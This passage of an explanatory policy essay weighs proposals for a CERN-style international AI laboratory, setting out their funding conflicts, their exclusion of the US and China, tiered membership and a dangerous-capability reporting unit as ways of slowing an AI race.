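Money could weaken these good intentions. The institution would earn nothing directly from publishing a model's weights, but it could charge for licences and for use of its own service. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that the service, meant for the most dangerous models, might bring in more than the research costs, and that member countries could share the surplus. An institution that earns more from models it calls dangerous has the same mixed motives as a company. It could avoid this by letting people whose budget doesn't depend on the income decide whether to publish. Under the current plan, representatives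 of the member countries would decide, and independent experts would only advise them.

### Can it slow a race without the racers?

None of the European plans includes the United States or China as a founding member, and most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries. The argument about shared knowledge of progress is therefore much weaker. French and German officials would know what their joint laboratory was doing, but their countries weren't racing each other, and officials in Brussels would learn nothing more about OpenAI's unreleased models.

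A European laboratory could even make the race more dangerous. Its supporters want Europe to catch up with the United States and China, and Petropoulos and colleagues want it to be able one day to improve on the world's most advanced systems. It would then be one more competitor, and in at least one of the race models, more competitors raise the chance of disaster. Europe may still have good reasons to build it, such as depending less on American companies, but those reasons have little to do with making the race safer.

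MAGIC would deal with the race directly, but only if every country able to build advanced AI joined and obeyed the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether this is politically feasible, but they imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national bans that could later become a treaty. The closest precedent, much closer than CERN, is the failed American plan of 1946 to put dangerous atomic work under one authority. Even with a joint laboratory, members would need inspections to check that nobody was training a large model in secret.

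If MAGIC worked, one closed organisation would do all the most advanced research. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that this could slow safety research, because several independent groups would probably try more ideas. They would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to keep secure. Most member countries would also have to trust reports about work that their own scientists couldn't see.

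### What supporters reply

Supporters can answer some of these objections by proposing that the institution start with safety research. Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least a quarter of its computing and staff spending for basic research, such as work on understanding what happens inside a model or guaranteeing limits on what it does. An institution that did only this kind of research would be much closer to CERN. It could publish most of its results, and American and Chinese scientists could join without giving away their countries' best methods.

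A shared institution modelled on CERN would still need someone to review its results before publication. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that makes a small, easily understood model as capable as a larger one. If the institution published it, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful. The institution's researchers would also need advanced models to study, so they would have to persuade companies to provide them or spend billions on training their own.

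The second reply is to grade access, as the two security tiers do. This would have the usual weaknesses of tiered access. The institution's leaders would also choose a programme's tier before its main research began, so they should at least review that choice when results arrive.

The third is to admit partners in steps. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, new countries could join the lower tier as partial members but would face stricter conditions for the upper one. Those conditions might include democracy and the rule of law, which would probably keep China out of the upper tier under its current political system. The steps would therefore enlarge a group of allies. Chinese scientists might still join the open research, but neither side would learn from this how far the other's secret work had got.

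Even open physics depends partly on politics. In 2024 CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire because of the invasion of Ukraine, although it kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory in Dubna, Russia. Governments would surely cut ties sooner in a shared AI project, because each side would worry that its partner was learning something useful.

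A smaller part of the plan may do more to address the race than the laboratory. Juijn and colleagues want a unit that would collect reports from AI companies about dangerous abilities, test the claims and warn the governments concerned. It would be separate from the regulators so that companies would be less afraid to report to it. The unit could do some of the work of an embedded evaluator and would cost far less than €30 billion. But it would help only if the leading American and Chinese companies took part, and a European institution couldn't force them to.
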